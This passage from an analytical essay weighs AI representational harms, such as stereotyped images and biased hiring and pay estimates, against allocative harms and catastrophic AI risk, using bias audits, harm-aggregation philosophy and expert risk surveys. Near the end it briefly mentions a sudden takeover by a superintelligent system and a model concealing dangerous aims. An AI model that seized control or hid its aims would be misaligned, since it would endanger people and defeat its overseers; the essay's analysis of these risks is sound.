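An estimate of effects can still be used, provided that nobody presents it as the whole moral case. The £34 million figure covers annoyance and changed beliefs. It doesn't include the value of a woman's equal standing, so someone can accept the figure and also judge that the pictures wrong her. When officials can't price a benefit, HM Treasury suggests that they draw up the plan with and without the feature that provides it, and show ministers the difference in cost. A company's managers could likewise consider a £5 million difference and decide whether to pay it because they think the pictures are wrong, even if the lowest estimate of the pictures'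 effects is correct.

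## Comparison with the unequal allocation of jobs, credit and services

Allocative harm is easier to measure than representational harm because it usually involves an identifiable victim, a date and a financial loss. An applicant who loses a job because of a biased screening tool has lost a known salary from a known employer. Someone who sees one more picture of a male doctor has no comparable loss to show a court. Courts are used to claims of allocative harm. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software nearly all of America's largest companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

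Comparing harms by adding up the monetary value of gains and losses can mislead. If a biased tool gives one applicant's job to another, the first loses a salary and the second gains one, so total income barely changes. The harm lies mostly in who loses and why, which the sum leaves out. Nobody gains from the distress a demeaning picture causes, so the sum could rank the picture as more harmful than the lost job.

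### Pay and callbacks

Researchers audit hiring models with a method from labour economics, submitting applications that differ only in signs of who the applicant is. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then in the role of a senior expert.

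The male versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gaps ran from $756 to $2,715, or 1.0 to 2.8 per cent of the women's average. With the Chinese model DeepSeek as the ordinary recruiter, the gap was $1,924. An employer that followed those estimates for five years, with no raises, would on average pay a woman $9,620 less than a man with the same record.

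Gender doesn't explain the whole gap, because Keita and colleagues had also given the two versions different descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. They separated the two influences in a further test with 300 résumés and four of the models. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent in three models and had no clear effect in the fourth. The male descriptions raised it by 1.0 to 2.9 per cent in every model and both roles. Some of these descriptions may have conveyed real information, since a "board committee chair" could reasonably expect more money. The $1,208 that came from the name, title and pronouns is therefore the better figure for what DeepSeek's bias would cost a woman.

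Gao, Jiang and Yan got nearly the opposite result when they instead asked 14 models whether to call applicants for entry-level jobs. They gave the models 24,024 pairs of applications with distinctively Black and White names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended calling applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, so someone with a Black name would get about one call fewer per 50 applications. In an earlier field experiment, human recruiters at large American companies favoured White names by 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women.

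Even here, individual victims are hard to identify. GPT-3.5 accepted the White applicant and refused the Black one in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The difference of 510 measures the disadvantage to the group, but some of the 953 refusals would have happened because of quirks of the two names unrelated to race, and no one can tell from these counts which ones.

A model can also favour a group in one decision and disfavour it in another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from around 2023 and found them 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Most of the models offered women lower pay, though the gap across all industries was under 3 cents in the dollar. If both averages applied to the same vacancies, a woman's expected pay would be at least 11 per cent higher than a man's, but each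 woman who took the lower offer would still have a fair complaint.

In credit and medical care, the software often produces only a score. Gao, Jiang and Yan cite Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022), who found that machine learning can predict loan repayment more accurately and still widen the gaps between racial groups. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so thousands of people could lose care without anyone seeing a stereotype. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 18 to 47 per cent.

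### From portrayals to decisions

The best-known evidence that pictures can affect hiring comes from an experiment on image search in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four obscure professions, such as wigmaking. For some professions, nine in ten of the pictures showed men, and for others half did. Participants then saw photographs of a man and a woman and chose one for the job. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing the balanced pictures.

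Most of that difference may have come from the balanced pictures. Before seeing any pictures, participants already thought that people in these professions were more likely to be men. The male-dominated pictures left this belief almost unchanged, while the balanced ones reversed it. In a second experiment with 137 people, male-dominated pictures did strengthen the belief. Both results suggest that a generator that keeps drawing men can at least preserve an assumption that other pictures would weaken. But participants had only two faces to go on, knew nothing about the profession and lost nothing by choosing badly, whereas an employer who reads applicants' records has much better information.

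Guilbeault and colleagues reported in 2025 that online pictures tend to show women as younger than men, most strongly in occupations with high status and pay. They then had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. The women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 11 months less relevant experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and being older raised men's scores more than women's.

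The 1.6-year distortion in age barely lowered the invented women's scores. When Guilbeault and colleagues controlled for name and occupation, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points to a score out of 100, so 1.6 years made a difference of less than a tenth of a point. That could decide only a near tie, and ChatGPT scored young women above young men. A real applicant would also notice if ChatGPT left a year off her career.

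The same study's evidence about human employers is mixed. People who had just found a picture of a woman in an occupation gave an estimate of its workers' age that was 5.5 years lower than the estimate from people who had found a picture of a man. The evidence on hiring is weaker. Participants who had not searched for occupations preferred younger recruits for jobs they associated with women, but this is a correlation, not an effect of the pictures. Solène Delecourt, one of the researchers, told Walsh, who wrote about the study for the University of California, that such misrepresentations could be widening gaps in the labour market. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments did not measure real employment outcomes.

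Portrayals of actual applicants can affect decisions more directly. Zollo and colleagues had five small language models summarise 250 invented résumés for a social work job, changing only the name and email address to suggest different ethnic groups. The summaries scored almost the same across groups on a standard measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A second language model, acting as the manager, then chose whom to interview. When it relied on summaries by Llama-2-7B, it chose White applicants at a 5 per cent higher rate than Black or Hispanic ones. The gap was much smaller when the researchers hid the names from Llama-2-7B but gave them to the simulated manager, so most of the bias came from the summaries.

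Another of the five models wrote a summary that described a "John Harris" at some length as compassionate and passionate about his work. The summary for "Diego Hernandez", who had the same résumé, was about a quarter shorter, and only Harris got the interview. In a further test by Keita and colleagues, the set of descriptions written for women led to lower salary estimates than the set written for men. Language models already tend to portray girls as warmer than boys and with less initiative, as the bedtime stories for sons and daughters showed. If they describe women this way in references and summaries, the stereotype could lower a woman's pay even if no one finds the wording offensive.

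### Counting a lost job once

Suppose stereotyped pictures lead an employer to think women make poor engineers, and a woman loses £10,000 in pay as a result. An analyst might value the harm from the employer's belief at £10,000 because of the pay she lost, then add £10,000 for the lost pay itself, counting the same loss twice.

Vlasceanu and Amodio estimated that about 16 of the 25 points in their hiring result came from changes in participants' beliefs about who does the job, and about 8 from other routes. An analyst who added the 16 points to the full effect would count them twice and get 41 points instead of 25. The split itself is uncertain, because participants stated their belief shortly before they chose a candidate, and some may simply have wanted to be consistent.

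The worked estimate for an image generator could also lead to double counting. Its value for a change in beliefs is based on the effect on women's life satisfaction, which would already include the effect of any jobs they lost. An analyst who wanted to list lost wages separately would first have to subtract their effect from that value.

One decision can cause two distinct harms. British employment tribunals award compensation for lost earnings and injury to feelings separately, because a woman who doesn't get a job may both lose income and suffer distress. Compensating her for both is not double counting as long as the award for injury to feelings excludes lost earnings.

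The rule changes when several companies could have prevented the same loss. If either the image company or the employer could have prevented the woman's £10,000 loss, each should count the full amount when deciding whether to act, provided the other won't act. A regulator who adds up the harm from both companies must count that loss only once.

### Recognition and redistribution

Philosophers were arguing about insult and material loss long before generative AI. In *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), Nancy Fraser and the German philosopher Axel Honneth debated redistribution (a fairer division of resources) and recognition (treating people as having equal standing). Engelmann and Susser draw on Fraser's work.

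Fraser thinks that neither economic injustice nor disrespect can be reduced to the other. A Black banker on Wall Street may be rich and still unable to get a taxi to stop for him. A skilled white man may lose his job when his factory closes after a merger, although nobody looks down on him for his race or sex. For Fraser, both injustices matter because they stop people from taking part in social life as equals, so a pattern of demeaning portrayals can be wrong even if no one loses money.

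Honneth thinks recognition is more basic than redistribution. He sees arguments about pay as partly arguments about whose work a society values, and points out that occupations tend to lose status when women come to dominate them. He could say the same about a model that estimated a lower salary for a candidate because her résumé stressed empathy, which would undervalue care as well as the person who provides it. If he is right, a sharp line between representational and allocative harm will often be artificial.

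Many people who study bias hold a simpler view, that portrayals matter mainly because they lead to unfair decisions. Delecourt's remark about the labour market fits this view. It is attractive because researchers can test it by checking whether people who see a portrayal go on to treat the group differently. In its strict form the view is too narrow, since someone who reads a slur about herself can be worse off without losing a job. But most of the measurable harm may still come from unfair decisions.

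Other critics see concern with representation as a distraction from economic inequality. In *The Trouble with Diversity* (2006), the literary scholar Walter Benn Michaels argued that Americans celebrate differences of identity instead of reducing the gap between rich and poor. An image generator that drew cleaners of every race and both sexes would satisfy many auditors without changing cleaners' wages. Fraser shares some of this worry. She wrote in 2000 that claims for recognition were displacing claims for redistribution, though she argued for pursuing both.

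The distraction argument is strongest when a company is praised for cheap changes to the images its AI generates while it avoids expensive changes to how it allocates jobs, credit or services. It is weaker as a claim about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction didn't consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms, so concern about one injustice may not reduce concern about another either. The argument has more force when applied to staff and money, which are more limited than concern.

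### Polite wording and biased decisions

A developer can improve what a model writes about a group without improving how it treats the group's members. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on short texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted those speakers 69 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for speakers of standard English.

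When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the models' strongest associations were all favourable, such as "brilliant", but their strongest associations with the dialect were all unfavourable, such as "lazy". The researchers also compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained on human feedback. That training had made the open stereotypes more favourable, which an audit of offensive statements would have recorded as progress, but it had no clear effect on the hidden ones.

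Those models are now obsolete, but later tests have found the same prejudice in newer ones. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated texts in African American English as less hireable, and that the difference was significant for 14 of the models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The models rated the standard English versions higher for qualities such as intelligence and politeness. The gap generally grew when a model rated both tweets together, as recruiting software might when ranking candidates. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half.

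In a side-by-side test, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect tended to make the bias worse, whereas Hofmann's team found that models responded more favourably when the prompt named the group. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Hofmann's prompts named African Americans and Kondapally's named a dialect. Developers have probably trained models harder to avoid insulting a race than to avoid treating a dialect as inferior.

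Llama-3.1-8B was tested both in this study and in the audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan. It favoured Black-sounding names more than any other model did in the hiring test, yet it marked down tweets in African American English. Its bias might therefore help an applicant with a Black-sounding name if she writes in standard English but hurt her if she writes in African American English. An audit that varied only the names would not detect the bias against the dialect.

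Attempts to make a model's language more inclusive can also lead it to overcorrect in its decisions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in a job advertisement led some models to favour non-White candidates, while mentions of "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which simple instructions against bias failed once the prompts included realistic detail about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A company that sells hiring software therefore needs to test the model's decisions directly, even if its explanations are courteous.

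### When one harm outweighs the other

A break-even calculation gives a rough comparison. DeepSeek's gap of $1,208 is about £930 at $1.30 to the pound. The estimate for an image generator with 100 million users was £34 million a year on the starting assumptions, and ranged from £1.5 million to about £1 billion.

| Estimated yearly harm from the pictures | Women underpaid by £930 for a year who would lose the same amount |
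|---|---|
| £1.5 million | 1,600 |
| £34 million | 37,000 |
| £1 billion | 1.1 million |

If many large employers used the same pay tool and followed its advice, it could easily affect 37,000 women. Under the starting assumptions, a widely used tool with this bias would therefore do more measurable harm than the image generator. The image generator would do more harm if its pictures' effect on beliefs faded over years instead of weeks, or if recruiters routinely ignored the pay tool.

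The comparison also depends on what the tool replaces. The estimate for pictures left out stereotypes that people would have seen anyway, and an estimate for hiring should likewise subtract the bias of the recruiters who would otherwise have set pay. If those recruiters would have underpaid women by 4 per cent, a tool that underpays them by 1.5 per cent reduces the harm, though each woman still has a claim to the missing 1.5 per cent.

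Even if a demeaning portrayal is wrong whatever its effects, as someone who accepts Fraser's view may argue, that doesn't necessarily make it more serious than unequal pay. An employer who offers a woman less than an otherwise identical man also treats her as less than the man's equal, so she can make the same complaint about her standing and has lost £930 as well.

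## Comparison with catastrophic risks

A biased pay tool costs women money this year, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen, so a comparison has to use the catastrophe's expected loss. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people who would each have lived another 40 years, the expected loss is 1 million deaths, or 40 million years of life.

### How many pictures would equal a catastrophe

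The worked estimate for an image generator assumed that people rate their lives at 7 out of 10. At that rating, the catastrophe's expected loss of 40 million years of life is worth 280 million WELLBYs. Under the estimate's starting assumptions, 1 billion extra stereotyped pictures caused 2,150 WELLBYs of harm in a year. It would therefore take about 130 trillion such pictures, or 16,000 for every person alive, to do as much harm as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

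| Chance of 100 million deaths | Expected loss in life-years | Pictures that would equal it | Years the generator would take to add them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 million | 1,300 trillion | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 40 million | 130 trillion | 130,000 |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 1.3 trillion | 1,300 |
| 0.0001% | 4,000 | 13 billion | 13 |

The harm from one year of the pictures would equal the expected harm from the catastrophe if the catastrophe's probability were about 1 in 13 million. The estimate of the pictures' harm ranges from 95 to about 63,500 WELLBYs, which puts the break-even probability between 1 in 300 million and 1 in 440,000.

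The ratio of 130,000 to 1 is misleading in some ways. It compares one year of harm from the pictures with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe that might cover a whole century. If it does, the yearly chance is about 0.01 per cent, and the ratio falls to 1,300 to 1. The estimate for the pictures also covers only one generator and one kind of stereotype. If all generated stereotypes reached ten times as many people, each person saw ten times as many, and each one did ten times the harm, the yearly total would be 2.15 million WELLBYs, close to the catastrophe's 2.8 million. On the other hand, the catastrophe is assumed to kill 100 million people, whereas extinction would kill about 80 times as many and prevent all later generations from existing.

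### What experts expect

In 2023 researchers asked 1,321 AI specialists how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 0 and 70 per cent. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who wanted an expected value and trusted every respondent equally would use the mean.

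Other groups disagree just as much. Kauk notes that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, give estimates that differ from specialists' by a factor of about ten. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (20 per cent) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9 per cent). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before the discussion, though people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

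Some of these estimates cover different outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could happen without extinction. Permanent disempowerment, which the 2023 question included, could also leave most people alive, so an analyst can't calculate expected deaths by multiplying these probabilities by the world's population.

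Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their answers were much closer together than the specialists' were, with a median of 10 per cent and the middle 90 per cent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their agreement is poor evidence that 10 per cent is right, because the models have probably absorbed published surveys. Of their explanations, 18 per cent mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources.

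These estimates can't be checked against past catastrophes of this kind, because there haven't been any. But the comparison with one image generator doesn't need much precision. If a specialist puts the chance of 100 million deaths at 5 per cent, and that estimate is 1,000 times too high, the expected toll is still 5,000 deaths, which is far more harm than a year of the generator's images would cause.

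### Adding headaches until they outweigh a death

The figure of 130 trillion pictures depends on the assumption that enough mild annoyance can be as bad as a death. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends that assumption on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. In his example, a vast number of people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person.

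The argument compares harms in steps, from death down to headaches. It is worse for enough people to suffer mutilation than for one to die. Further down, it is worse for many people to sprain an ankle than for one to break one, and worse for a great many people to have a headache than for one to sprain an ankle. If every comparison holds, and if "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the comparisons or deny that "worse than" carries over. They might say that one death is worse than the mutilation of everybody in the universe, which Norcross finds incredible.

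Norcross adds that societies already trade lives for convenience when they raise speed limits. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. It also argues that it is better for the five million to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day, so one death is better than five million such headaches.

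In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that the main argument relies on a false assumption and that the comparison with everyday trade-offs is dubious. A sceptic could point out that the harms in the chain might keep getting smaller without ever becoming as small as a headache. They could also point out that drivers who enjoy a higher speed limit share its risks, whereas the innocent person who dies to spare others their headaches gets nothing in return.

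If Norcross is right that harms aggregate fully, every annoying picture counts, and enough of them could outweigh a massacre. This view gives mild representational harms their best chance of outweighing deaths. But the table of pictures and catastrophes already assumes it, and the catastrophe still usually outweighs the pictures.

### Refusing to add

The philosopher John Taurek (1977) rejected such totals altogether in *Should the numbers count?*, arguing that a large number of minor headaches "does not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". Likewise, if five people drown, none of them loses more because the other four drown too. Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save five strangers or one, so that each person had an equal chance. Sanders describes the same procedure for a choice between one person and a planet of ten billion.

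On this view, 130 trillion pictures are no worse than the annoyance they cause the person who minds them most. But the catastrophe is likewise no worse than the loss to its worst-off victim. If a mob is about to kill one man because of a hateful video, his death would be as great a loss as any in the catastrophe, and the 100 million other victims would not make the catastrophe worse than his death.

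In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) reconstructs one of Taurek's arguments with two strangers, one about to lose his life and the other an arm. The second man may save his own arm instead of the first man's life. If a bystander's duty must be the same as his, the bystander may save the arm too. Parfit asks whether their duties could differ, and one obvious reason they might is that the arm belongs to the second man and not to the bystander. Parfit also responds to the appeal to equality by arguing that larger numbers matter because each person counts equally.

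A more famous example comes from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room with a crushed hand, receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him immediately only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon says they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment compares with his pain. Bertram doubts that most people would agree.

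Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, keeps the verdict but says it was a mistake to rule out adding up different people's reasons. Viewers who have paid for an uninterrupted match normally have a claim against the company, but Jones's pain suspends that claim, so there is nothing to add up. When the company plans routine maintenance, however, the viewers' claims count, and it should choose a time when few people are watching. Whether a small harm matters depends on its size, the decision being made, and the relationship between the people involved.

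An AI company could reason in the same way. The annoyance of many users is a good reason to change its default pictures of doctors, but it may deserve no weight when the company decides whether to finish its safeguards against biological weapons. These judgments are consistent because they concern different decisions.

### Claims strong enough to count against a life

Many people want to add up serious harms but not trivial ones. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagines a health official who can either save one young adult's life or prevent some number of cases of paraplegia. In a second case, the official can either save the life or prevent some number of day-long mild headaches. Voorhoeve thinks that enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over the life, but that no number of headaches should.

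In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9 per cent gave that pair of answers. Another 31.2 per cent thought that no number of cases of either condition should take priority over the life, and 4.1 per cent thought that enough cases of either should. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or members of a philosophers' mailing list, and people interested in the question were probably more likely to reply.

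Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking what a person could permissibly do for themselves. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own medicine instead of giving it to a dying stranger, though giving it away would be admirable. It would be wrong to keep the medicine just to avoid a headache. The risk of paraplegia can therefore be weighed against a stranger's life, but a headache can't.

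Ten minutes of annoyance a year clearly fails this test. A woman could not justifiably refuse to save a stranger just to avoid seeing ten pictures of male doctors. Being forced out of a career by years of hostile treatment might pass, as might developing lasting depression. Being murdered by people stirred up by propaganda would pass. Enough grave representational harms could therefore outweigh a death, even though no number of mild ones could.

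It therefore matters how the harm from changed beliefs is distributed. A loss of 1,200 WELLBYs, the starting estimate for that harm, could mean that 1,200 women each lose one point of life satisfaction for a year because employers turn them down. It could also mean that 1.2 million women each lose a thousandth of a point for a year. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the first loss might count against a life, but the second would not. The worked estimate can't distinguish between these cases, and neither can an experiment that reports only an average effect.

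The rule also has a consistency problem. Enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death, enough cases of something slightly milder outweigh the paraplegia, and so on down to headaches. Yet a death outweighs any number of headaches, so someone who followed the rule through a series of choices could return to an option they had already rejected. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve has not solved this problem. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the approach against related objections from the philosopher Patrick Tomlin. Voorhoeve's examples also put only one kind of claim on each side, while real decisions can involve several. A biased model might annoy millions of people, end the careers of a few of them and contribute to one death.

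| View | Mild annoyance at pictures | Deaths or lasting damage from portrayals |
|---|---|---|
| Add everything | Counts, and could outweigh deaths in large enough numbers | Counts according to its size |
| Add nothing across people | Stays mild however many people feel it | Each victim's loss matters, but more victims don't make it worse |
| Add only serious claims | Doesn't count against a life, but counts against other mild harms | Counts, and adds up |

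### One person's share of the risk

In a world of 8.2 billion people, a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million gives each person about a 1 in 8,200 chance of dying in it. The expected loss per person is 0.034 WELLBYs, equivalent to being one point less satisfied with life for about 12 days. On the same measure, the estimate for the pictures was ten minutes a year for each female user.

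A woman who cared only about her own welfare would thus have about 1,800 times as much at stake in the catastrophe. If the 1 per cent covers a century, her yearly stake is still 18 times as large. But if a racist campaign made someone one point less satisfied for a month, that person would lose more from the campaign than from the risk of catastrophe, even on the higher figure.

Philosophers disagree about whether to judge people's complaints before or after chance determines who is hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which 100 people work in a field with a hidden mine. Another person could disarm it but would certainly catch pneumonia. If the mine is left in place, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Beforehand, each worker has only a 1 per cent chance of injury, so the person who would catch pneumonia seems to have the stronger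 complaint. Afterwards, the injured worker has by far the strongest complaint, and most people think the mine should be disarmed.

Unlike the mine, the catastrophe has a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody. This weakens the case for treating the risk as if it were somebody's certain death, but it doesn't justify ignoring it. People have reason to fit smoke alarms even though a fire is unlikely.

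### Incomparable harms and limits on conduct

Some people would object that an insult and a death have no common measure. Norcross defines two outcomes as incomparable when neither is better and they are not even roughly equal. But calling two outcomes incomparable doesn't tell anyone which to choose, because both options are wrong if an act must be at least as good as every alternative to be permissible, and both are allowed if it is enough that no alternative is better.

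The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that very different things are often comparable. It may be hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but both were more creative than a hopeless painter. Similarly, a massacre is plainly worse than one picture that a viewer barely notices. Chang also thinks that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, they are not equal, and a small improvement to one doesn't necessarily make it better than the other. The lasting humiliation of a minority and a number of serious injuries might be on a par. If so, a regulator could reasonably prioritize either, and a more precise estimate might not help it choose.

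Dignity could also limit what organisations may do, rather than being one factor weighed against others. A company then couldn't excuse a chatbot that insulted its Roma customers by pointing out that the profits paid for pandemic research. A customer has grounds to object to being treated as an inferior even if the insult does no measurable damage and other people benefit.

Limits work best for flagrant conduct. They are harder to apply to pictures of doctors, because no single picture violates a limit. Any large model will occasionally produce something insulting, so a company that accepted a limit of zero could never release one. Limits are also little help in dividing a prevention budget, since a company that respects its users' dignity may still have to choose between two research projects.

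American safety law often demands more precaution than a comparison of costs and benefits would justify. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* defends this on the grounds that serious physical harm takes away people's ability to lead normal lives. That reasoning supports strict limits on catastrophic risk at least as strongly as it supports limits on how AI portrays people. It might justify restricting a hate campaign that left people afraid to go outside, but it would hardly justify restricting a birthday card that used a stereotype.

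### Present harms and uncertain disasters

People who want to put present harms first can point out that somebody is already suffering them. An auditor can measure whether a change to a model altered the share of doctors it depicts as male, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented. The targets of demeaning portrayals often belong to groups that have been mistreated for generations. Asking them to wait means they keep bearing harm while researchers try to protect everyone else from a disaster that may never happen. And if a large enough hypothetical loss can justify any expense, people can get resources by inventing frightening scenarios.

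This is a serious argument, but the outputs are more certain than their effects. Audits show conclusively that models produce stereotypes, but the experiments have not established whether ordinary use of a generator changes anyone's attitudes. The complaint about injustice is stronger. It could justify giving extra weight to harms that fall on disadvantaged groups, but even a weight of ten would raise the starting estimate only to 21,500 WELLBYs. It is more persuasive as a claim about what companies owe to the people they portray, which doesn't depend on the total harm.

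Those who put catastrophes first reply that some mistakes can't be corrected. A company can replace harmful pictures and a society can apologise for an insult, though neither undoes what people have already been through. But after an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Uncertainty about the probability of a catastrophe also doesn't by itself make the expected loss small. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 10 per cent should calculate the expected loss using the average, about 5 per cent.

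Some moral theories count extinction as even worse because of the number of future people who would never exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is hard for contractualists such as Scanlon to accommodate, because they think principles must be justifiable to each individual, and if humanity dies out there is no future individual to complain. The people alive at the time would still have the strongest possible complaints, so the difficulty concerns how much priority extinction deserves over a disaster that killed most of them.

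Bengio's estimate of 20 per cent and a forecaster's much lower one are both judgements that evidence about AI systems could change. Forecasters can therefore best answer the charge of speculation by saying what evidence would lower their estimates. If they can't name any, they are asking others to accept the estimate on trust, and a regulator has less reason to act on it.

### Whether social harms could build up to a catastrophe

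Representational harms and catastrophic risks might not be separate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken societies until a shock they would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has destroyed nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, people riot, governments dealing with crises at home struggle to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

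This scenario is built around manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, with no separate category for stereotyping. Kasirzadeh mentions manipulation that amplifies existing prejudices and includes hate speech in a longer list of social risks, but notes that not every social risk has existential implications. A supporter who wants to include representational harm must therefore explain how it could contribute to existential risk. The most plausible explanation is that demeaning portrayals reduce trust between groups, which then fail to help one another in a crisis.

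Some evidence supports the start of that chain. Two experiments in the Campbell review found that exposure to hateful material reduced trust between groups, and propaganda has contributed to violence in places that were already hostile. This evidence doesn't show that generated stereotypes, such as pictures that depict doctors as men, have the same effects. To test the chain for these stereotypes, researchers could measure trust between groups in several countries before and after a company changed its model's defaults in some of them. They would also need to learn whether towns with less trust between groups recover more slowly from the same flood or blackout, after allowing for poverty and the quality of local government.

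Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies depend on one another far more, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic only partly supports this reply, because it badly disrupted societies but did not make them collapse. The second objection is that the account is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is complex and that monitoring could reveal early warning signs. This is fair as a research plan, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test it. But until someone specifies those signs and their thresholds, almost any period of social trouble would seem to fit the account.

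Even a weak link could matter. Suppose stereotypes raised the chance of the 100 million deaths by one part in 100,000, from 1 per cent to 1.00001 per cent. The expected loss would rise by 2,800 WELLBYs, more than the starting estimate of all the other harm from the generator's pictures. No study could detect so small a change. Showing that stereotypes have small effects therefore can't refute the link, but a plausible story isn't enough to establish it either. Clumsy attempts to correct stereotypes, such as Google's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, could also raise the risk by reducing trust.

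### What the next pound or researcher achieves

A company can't use the totals to decide where to spend its next £5 million, because they don't measure how much harm the money would prevent. On the starting assumptions, £5 million would remove the extra stereotyped pictures and prevent 2,150 WELLBYs of harm a year. Spending the same amount on catastrophic risk would match one year of that benefit if it lowered the chance of 100 million deaths by 1 in 13 million.

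That depends on how much the work achieves. Suppose £1 billion of research could cut the chance from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and each pound contributed equally. £5 million would then prevent an expected loss of 140,000 WELLBYs, 65 times as much as changing the pictures for a year. If the £1 billion only cut the chance to 0.999 per cent, £5 million would prevent an expected loss of 1,400 WELLBYs, and changing the pictures would be the better investment. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the value of further spending probably falls once researchers have used the best ideas.

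Someone can think catastrophic risk is far more serious and still want a company that sells an illustration tool to fix the representational harms in its pictures first. But a laboratory that trains the most capable models may be one of the few organisations able to reduce catastrophic risk, so diverting its specialists to representational harms could seriously hinder that work.

Work on representational harms and work on catastrophic risks compete when they need the same scarce resources. Reading about extinction may not reduce people's concern about immediate harms, but an engineer testing how a model portrays people has less time to test whether it can help with cyberattacks, and both tests may need the same computers in the last weeks before a release. A sociologist who studies stereotypes couldn't simply move to a team working on pathogens. The money may not come from safety work either,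 since a company could pay for better pictures with money it would otherwise spend on advertising.

Some methods address both kinds of risk. Kasirzadeh cites interpretability, the study of why a model produces what it does. Researchers developed interpretable models to address social risks such as bias, and others now examine the inner workings of large models for dangerous behaviour. A method that could find and remove hidden prejudice, such as the bias against African American English in models that praise African Americans, might also help against a model that conceals dangerous aims.

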